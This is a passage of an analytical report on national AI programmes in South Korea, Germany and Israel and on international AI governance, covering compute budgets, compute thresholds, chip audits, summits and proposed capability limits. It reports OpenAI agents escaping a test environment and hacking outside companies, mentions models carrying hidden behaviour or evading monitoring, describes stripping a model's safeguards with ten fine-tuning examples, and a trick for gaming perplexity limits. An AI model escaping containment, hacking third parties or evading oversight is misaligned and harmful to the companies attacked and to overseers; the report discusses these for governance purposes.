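The teams' share of chips was small by that standard. From August each received about 1,000 B200s, which Ahn reports would cost 40 billion won (about $30 million) to rent for six months. If a team used them all for a single training run at 40% of top speed, the total would be:

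**1,000 × 0.4 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP**

That is about 45 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and more than was used for any Korean model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It is only 3% of what xAI used for Grok-3 in 2025. The project has so far missed its own target, but it gave several Korean companies practice at a scale they had not reached before. SK Telecom's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters.

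### The frontier programme

By the August result, the ministry already doubted the contest could reach its goal. Ministers said the field had changed in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking ability. In August, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project's evaluation system lagged behind global standards. In late September, the press reported that the ministry might cancel the final round. Bae answered on Facebook that the round would go ahead and that the country also needed a separate frontier programme.

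Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the idea that circumstances had changed. American and Chinese models were already improving in 2025, Han wrote, and "what was lacking was our strategy." That is a fair criticism of the target, because anyone who had followed the field since GPT-3 could have predicted that the leading developers would keep improving their models.

The government now has two tracks:

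| | National foundation model project | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2025 | Planned for March 2027 |
| Aim | Models for industry and public services, close to widely used open-weight models | A model close to China's best |
| Participants | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, with two finalists due in February 2027 | Open to any Korean company |
| Chips | About 1,000 B200s per team | 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips |
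| Form of support | Chips on loan | State investment in return for shares, with matching private money |

The state's share of the frontier programme is about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for chips and 800 billion for training data. *Science ministry to invest 9.4 trillion won in AI next year* (Seo, 2026) reports that the data budget should buy about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality text. DeepSeek trained V3 on almost 15 times as many tokens, so the new data can only supplement what the developers already have.

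The ministry first planned to give this work to the contest's two finalists. According to *Frontier AI was not ordered by the president* (Seo, 2026), Bae told parliament in October that raising each company's support from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. The ministry therefore chose an open call and switched from giving grants to taking shares, so that the public could receive part of any profit. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, replied that a company with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion from private investors could become a privileged monopoly. In October the ministry had not decided whether to set up such a company.

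Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It kept AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, about 85% more than in 2026, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and talent to develop a top-class model (Kim, *Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI*, 2026). A day earlier, the financial regulator said a joint state and private fund would invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related industries in 2027 (The Korea Herald, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*, 2026). Ryu had planned to invite bids for the frontier programme as soon as the budget passed.

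#### What 10,000 chips could do

According to Nvidia's published speeds, a Rubin chip is as fast as four to nine H100s, depending on the number format. Ten thousand Rubin chips would therefore equal 40,000 to 90,000 H100s, or 3% to 6% of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Running for 100 days at 40% of top speed, they could supply roughly 1.4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok-3, an American model from 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so South Korea could train a model on about the same scale some two or three years later.

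These figures depend on how the ministry counts chips. The budget comes to about $285,000 per chip, so it probably also covers servers, networking and buildings.

Ryu, the vice minister, calls competing on equal terms with the richest American companies unrealistic and aims for a level close to China's top models (Ahn 2026, *The national model project will continue*). This goal is plausible because DeepSeek trained strong models with far fewer chips than its American rivals. But the best Chinese models are mostly free to download, so if the programme succeeds, Korean users will get a model roughly as capable as one they could already have had for free. The Korean model's value would then lie in security and control, and the ministry should judge it by those.

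Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it works, which would leave the first project with little purpose (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that industry often needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models. This is true, but developers usually make small models by training them on the output of large ones, so the two tracks would work better as one programme than as competing projects.

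#### Finding users

A national model also needs customers. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a chatbot service that runs on Korean models. The money would pay to rent about 2,000 B200 chips, which the ministry expects to serve 10 million people a day. In August the ministry chose three groups to run the service, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT.

Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University told Kim that the state should be the first customer of Korean AI companies, because a sales record helps them win other buyers. Ko also warned that ministries building their own chatbots could take business from those companies.

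The government is also buying access to foreign models. From March 2027 it will spend about 20 billion won on joint university subscriptions to paid AI tools, according to *Joint AI subscriptions for university students from next March* (Ahn, 2026). One purpose is to give universities more bargaining power with foreign suppliers. The subscriptions are sensible for students, who need good tools now, but by funding them the government acknowledges that independence is still some way off.

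### Germany: a modest aim and shared computers

The German project OpenGPT-X had a much easier goal. According to TU Dresden's *Multilingual and open source* (2024), it aimed to build an open-source language model that met Europe's multilingual needs, and its partners declared this achieved when they released Teuken-7B on 26 November 2024. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with about €14 million from the economics ministry. Its ten partners included Aleph Alpha and the two Fraunhofer research institutes that led the project.

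Teuken has 7 billion parameters and covers all 24 official languages of the EU. About half of its training text was in European languages other than English, compared with 8% for Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.1. Its custom tokenizer splits text in these languages into fewer pieces, which makes the model cheaper to run in German, Finnish or Hungarian.

Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* reports results on three tests in 21 languages. Teuken, the OpenGPT-X project's model, had the best average among open models of its size, although it came second on each individual test. The project chose the tests, and many larger models did better. But OpenGPT-X did not aim to beat larger models, and it succeeded by its own standard. Companies may use Teuken commercially and run it on their own machines.

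The partners trained Teuken on JUWELS, a public supercomputer in Jülich. Germany has since opened a far larger one at the same site, JUPITER, which the EU co-financed. It began operating in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. A developer with the whole machine for 100 days could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the total used to train Grok-3. In practice, climate scientists, physicists and many others share it.

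By October 2025 the EU had also selected 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them. Start-ups and smaller companies can apply for free computing time. The fast route offers up to 50,000 chip-hours:

**50,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 7 × 10^22 FLOP**

An award of about 50,000 chip-hours is under a quarter of GPT-3's training compute and would cost about $100,000 to rent at $2 an hour. It is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. Companies can apply for more, but they face a longer review, and no award comes close to the 320 million chip-hours used to train Grok-3.

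The EU's planned "gigafactories" are meant to close part of this gap. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a handful of sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If these chips matched the H100, one site would have about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's current capacity. The gigafactories would give Europe more computing power but would not make it independent, because Nvidia would most likely supply the chips.

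### Israel: computing power and research

Israel's public AI programme has concentrated on infrastructure and research, and has not tried to build a national rival to GPT-4. The government put 500 million shekels into the first phase. In September 2024 it announced a second phase of the same size, running until 2027, which brings the total to about $270 million.

In January 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency, chose the cloud company Nebius to build a national supercomputer. The project had a budget of about 500 million shekels ($140 million), including a state grant of 160 million shekels. Nebius opened the site in October 2025 with about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

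If one user had all 4,000 chips for 100 days, it could train a model using about 100 times the compute used for GPT-3. Israeli researchers and start-ups will have much smaller shares, but they can now rent modern chips in Israel. The programme thus meets its main aim, though it relies on a Dutch-based company and American chips.

Israeli researchers used less compute by adapting an existing model to Hebrew. In 2024 the research group Dicta released DictaLM 2.0, which it made by training Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, on about 200 billion more tokens of Hebrew and English. By the usual formula, this additional training took less than 3% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The group also added Hebrew words to the model's vocabulary, so that Hebrew text needed fewer tokens.

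### The sums beside one company's spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion, or about $250 million a day, on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly for servers and data centres.

| Programme | Sum | In dollars | Alphabet spends this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-X | €14 million | $15 million | 1.5 hours |
| State grant for Israel's supercomputer | 160 million shekels | $44 million | 4 hours |
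| Israel's national AI programme, both phases | 1 billion shekels | $270 million | 26 hours |
| South Korea's frontier programme, state share | 4.7 trillion won | $3.5 billion | 2 weeks |
| EU fund for gigafactories | €20 billion | $21 billion | 12 weeks |

Alphabet's figure also covers search, video and cloud customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in model development. But Alphabet planned to roughly double its spending in 2026, while most of the public programmes spread theirs over several years. South Korea could narrow the gap with wider public spending. President Lee Jae Myung announced 2027 spending of 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). Even that would equal little more than two months of Alphabet's spending in 2025.

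### Build, adapt or pool?

#### Building a national model

A government that controls a model's weights can use the model for defence, health or tax records without sending data abroad, and no foreign company can withdraw it. Engineers who train a model also learn things they can't learn by using someone else's, as the later careers of China's WuDao researchers show.

Critics can answer that downloading open weights already provides most of this control, and that users will not choose a weaker model out of patriotism. When a domestic model falls behind, local companies may turn to a foreign one, as Kakao did when it decided to put ChatGPT in its messaging app.

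Supporters of national models reply that a country has secure access only to the current version of an open model. Developers release weights when it suits their business, and could stop. A country with no team of its own would then be left with an ageing model and nobody who could replace it. This is a good reason to keep a capable team and regularly train a competitive mid-sized model, but a weaker one for spending $3.5 billion on a single attempt to catch up, since a team can keep its skills with much smaller runs.

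#### Adapting open weights

Adapting an existing model is by far the cheapest way to get a good model in a national language. DictaLM shows that a small group can do it, and each new release from Alibaba, Mistral or DeepSeek gives local developers a better starting point at no cost.

The main risk is that whoever adapts a model inherits properties they can't inspect. Nobody outside the original company knows exactly what text the model learned from, and a Chinese model may repeat official positions on political questions. A developer could also have trained its model to behave badly in rare situations that ordinary tests would miss. South Korea's exclusion of Naver over one borrowed component shows how seriously some governments take a model's origin.

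Further training can remove much of the political slant, and a country can compare base models from several countries. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, so a borrowed model is a poor choice for weapons or power grids. For a chatbot that answers questions about school enrolment, the risk seems small compared with the savings. Most public uses are more like the chatbot, so adapting an existing model is the best default for countries with small budgets.

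#### Pooling among middle powers

If a leading model costs too much for one country, several could fund it together. Ten governments that each matched South Korea's $3.5 billion would have $35 billion, enough for many training runs on Grok-3's scale. They could also combine their strengths. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the Netherlands has ASML, and Canada and France have developers with recent experience.

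But the partners would have to agree where to put the machines, which companies to favour and who could use the model. South Korea could not give one large grant to two domestic companies without a dispute over favouritism, and ten countries would have ten sets of companies to satisfy. Decisions would probably be slow in a field where a few months' delay matters. The group would still buy its accelerators from American companies, so the US government could stop the project.

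Europe's shared supercomputers are a partial answer, because governments there already divide costs and computing time by agreed rules and didn't first have to agree on a single model to build. Researchers from many countries trained BLOOM, a large model, together on a public machine, although it was less capable than the best company models of its year. Private companies can pool resources more quickly, as Cohere and Aleph Alpha did with their merger, but the resulting company answers to its shareholders and to the countries where it has offices.

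Sharing computers is therefore better tested than sharing a frontier model. It also commits governments to less. A German or Korean developer with guaranteed time on a joint machine could train its own model, and if that model failed, the next team could still use the chips.

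## Does concentration make international agreement easier?

Concentration makes it clear whose consent an international agreement needs, but it has not made it much easier to get. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to exchange methods for testing AI models and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the models its companies may train.

Concentration could make international agreement easier because few companies and countries can train a frontier model, and they depend on a few chip suppliers. An agreement would therefore need few parties, and inspectors could check compliance by tracking chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that rules could focus on five to ten large companies. Belfield also finds AI more concentrated than nuclear technology. Each item controlled by the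 Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

### How few can train a frontier model?

Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on larger training runs, and accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the argument. There is now evidence of such improvements. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

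A run of 10^26 FLOP takes less than a quarter of the compute xAI used for Grok-3 in 2025. With H100 chips at 40% of top speed for 100 days, it would need:

**10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips**

That is 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and renting it at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. Huawei's Horinger campus could do the calculation in about five weeks. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer would take four months, and South Korea's planned frontier cluster at most ten weeks. Several countries have, or will soon have, enough hardware for a run of this size. They don't have Anthropic's methods, which Anthropic believes make its training more efficient than its competitors', but methods spread, as they did after GPT-3.

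*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken only of most models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. That correction is fair, but an agreement would still have to cover models slightly behind the strongest, because they can still be dangerous.

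### Suppliers, vetoes and inspections

The dependence on a few chip suppliers is the best-supported part of the argument, but it complicates diplomacy. Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips, is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state. Taiwan's cooperation would probably have to come through TSMC and the United States.

Having few parties also has a disadvantage: if an agreement needs only two countries, either can block it, and the two that matter most here are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign a treaty limiting their missile defences in 1972, during the Cold War, but each side could check much of that treaty with its own satellites. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are calculating. Even the margin of error in the satellite-based estimate of Horinger's capacity is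 several times the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors would therefore need information from the chips themselves. Belfield describes a register that gives every advanced chip an identity number, with random audits to confirm that each chip is where its owner says it is. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

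Random checks can be effective even against a small hidden run. If it occupies 2% of the chips at a site, 200 independent checks have a good chance of reaching at least one of them:

**1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%**

The auditor would still have to tell secret training apart from ordinary work for customers. Unregistered chips are a larger problem. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China has enough smuggled chips for more than twenty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, although they are scattered among many owners. Millions of legally sold chips also lack any built-in means of reporting.

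### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have already used concentration by setting compute thresholds, which place duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a set level. Regulators would prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly, but they often learn about these only after training, whereas a developer can estimate compute beforehand.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to models on the European market, wherever their developers are based.

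President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, and required developers to report training runs above it, and their safety tests, to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's law SB 53 uses the same threshold for large developers.

#### Which models of 2020 to 2023 would have passed?

The table shows the most compute-intensive documented models from each country. The figure for Qwen-72B is the usual estimate, 6 × 72 billion parameters × 3 trillion tokens. Belfield gives the figure for GPT-4, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the figure for Gemini Ultra.

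| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | United States | 5 × 10^25 | 500% |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2 × 10^25 | 200% |
| Falcon-180B | United Arab Emirates | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| PaLM | United States | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Qwen-72B | China | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Chinchilla | United Kingdom | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Israel | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
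| Luminous (largest version) | Germany | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5% |
| HyperCLOVA (82 billion parameters) | South Korea | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5% |

Only GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were clearly above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no model reached the American one. Inflection-2, from another American company, was close to the European threshold, according to its developer. Baidu never disclosed the compute for ERNIE 4.0. Based on these years alone, the European threshold would have placed duties on two or three American companies and almost nobody else.

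#### How many pass now?

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the total.

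McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the forecast for 10^26 FLOP may be too high, since a leading company has kept many of its new models below that level. Nobody outside the companies can give a reliable count for late 2026.

Regulators could keep the number of regulated models small by using a moving threshold. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 (range 6 to 35). But a model does not become safer because someone else has trained a larger one. If a model's ability to break into computer systems is dangerous today, that ability will still be dangerous when dozens of companies can reproduce it, and by then a moving threshold will exclude most of those companies.

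Fixed thresholds can also miss important models. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. According to McCandlish, relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP left that incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June and expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors. That gives its recommendation some credibility, though Anthropic can also afford the compliance costs better than a start-up can.

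### Open weights and excluded countries

A compute threshold applies to the developer, but anyone can copy a downloadable model across a border in hours. Its safety training can then be easy to undo. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. That takes far too little computation to reach any threshold or attract a chip inspector's attention. The researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API as well as to Meta's Llama 2, so keeping the weights private isn't a complete defence.

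Concentration still helps before a model is released, because only a few companies train the strongest open-weight models. An agreement could require them to test a model before publishing it. However, the best of these companies are Chinese, so an agreement without China would leave out the models that spread most easily.

Gomes raises a different objection on behalf of countries that can't train leading models. If the leading countries restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users elsewhere will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services or suppliers outside the rules. This weakens oversight and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. These countries also have little reason to enforce rules they didn't help to write.

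The usual reply is to offer cooperating countries something in return. Belfield proposes giving them access to chips and a share of the benefits of AI research. The nuclear system rests on a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian technology. But India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having them.

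### What governments and companies have agreed

The main public agreements on AI safety are broad and voluntary. Twenty-eight countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in England in November 2023. All five countries at the centre of the 2021 race, the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Germany, joined it. In the declaration, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but they set no limits on training and appointed no inspectors.

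They also commissioned a scientific review, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It lists 75 contributing experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. All five countries had an adviser on the panel. Its members disagreed about how likely the most extreme risks were and how fast AI would advance, which made it harder for governments to agree on when to act.

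Agreement among the five did not last through the next two summits:

| Summit | Main statement | Which of the five joined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on AI safety | All five |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | United States, South Korea, Israel and Germany |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China, South Korea and Germany |

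Dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed another declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. It again imposed no binding duties, and was easier to support partly because it committed them to little.

#### The Seoul company commitments

The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would not develop or deploy it at all. The original signatories from the five countries were:

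- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics
- **China:** Zhipu AI

No Israeli or German company signed, so AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha were absent. The other four signatories came from Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, including 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

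The list covered the leading American developers well but missed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which now build China's strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a separate set of safety commitments, though, organised by a Chinese industry association in December 2024. Signatories to the Seoul commitments set their own risk limits and judge for themselves whether they have passed them, so the promises would not have been enforceable even if every developer had signed.

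#### Government institutes and the United Nations

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and six other countries, plus the EU. Germany took part only through the EU, and China and Israel were not founding members. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now emphasises measurement and evaluation. Shared test methods are useful to any future agreement, but the network cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

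The United Nations includes countries that the smaller groups leave out. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UN can therefore give excluded countries a voice, but it does not yet have the support of the country with most of the computing power.

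China made its own proposal in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and the government suggested basing it in Shanghai. Each of the two leading countries thus prefers an institution in which it would have the most influence.

#### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

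Presidents Trump and Xi went further in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they agreed at the White House in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, although Trump also said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep America's lead. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new dialogue on "superintelligence", in which the two governments would also compare ways of testing models before release. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

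The US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Officials had also not explained who would staff the alert channel or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Still, an alert channel needs much less trust than a limit on training, because either side can send a warning without opening its data centres to the other.

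### Proposals for stronger institutions

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 before the first summit, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency for AI. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. But they also wrote that the number of developers was rising and the cost of development falling each year. Falling costs would make inspection harder. The three thought that stopping superintelligence entirely would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

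American companies returned to the idea in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and OpenAI soon joined it in asking for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed linked national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports, and argued that the United States should lead.

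Belfield sets out a fuller design:

| Institution | What it would do | How it would gain members |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Share research and benefits, agree safeguards and monitor national regulators | Access to the benefits of AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Track advanced chips and bar exports to countries without certified regulation | Permission to import chips |
| US-led alliance | Move the largest training runs into a joint public and private project | Access to the project's chips and models |

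The agency would develop in stages, with government institutes first testing models together, then agreeing on safeguards, and only later inspecting data centres. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that required most countries to accept its inspections did not enter into force until 1970. Such a delay is a serious weakness when the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American leaders.

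Access to chips is a strong incentive for Germany or South Korea, whose developers rely on Nvidia. It would work less well on China, which turned down most of the H200 chips it was offered in 2026 and would not easily accept inspections in return for more.

The US-led alliance avoids this problem by starting without China. Its members already have most of the world's computing power and could agree on common security rules faster. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage. But an alliance that trains ever stronger models gives China a reason to speed up, and its rules would not cover the Chinese models downloaded around the world. An agency that included China would be slower to create but could address both problems.

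### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for leading developers to accept common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

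Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training:

**perplexity = e^loss, where loss = −(average of ln p)**

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among six equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips, so it avoids the weakness in compute thresholds that Anthropic's disclosure revealed.

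Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check it or a penalty for breaking it. They argue that companies should act together because a careful company otherwise falls behind. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

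#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, answered for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

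Perplexity does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. On Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

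Kaplan also warned that companies could make a model's perplexity worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

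Kaplan still worries that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. He would also track how capable a finished model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these faults, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They worry more that, once the limit is in place, a company that breaks it could advance very quickly if researchers have kept finding better algorithms they cannot use. Spies could also steal the algorithms and use them elsewhere.

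#### Could it bind Chinese developers?

Neither proposal could bind Chinese developers by itself, because both depend on companies choosing to take part. A limit at the present American level would not affect them at first. By Raschka's index, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. If its developer kept up its pace while American companies made no progress, it would catch up in March 2027. If the gap is instead the eight to ten months found on secret tests, it would catch up between August and October.

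Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend heavily on copying answers from American models, as the US government alleges. American companies would be taking a considerable risk by counting on that slowdown.

The Chinese government could impose a limit by adding a capability test to the approval it already requires before companies open chatbots to the public. It would also have to regulate research models and downloadable weights, which the 2023 rules largely did not cover. It is unlikely to do this for a standard that two American companies wrote and that American companies would measure for themselves. The new dialogue on testing methods is a more promising place to start, since both governments would need to trust the same measurements before either could accept a limit based on them.
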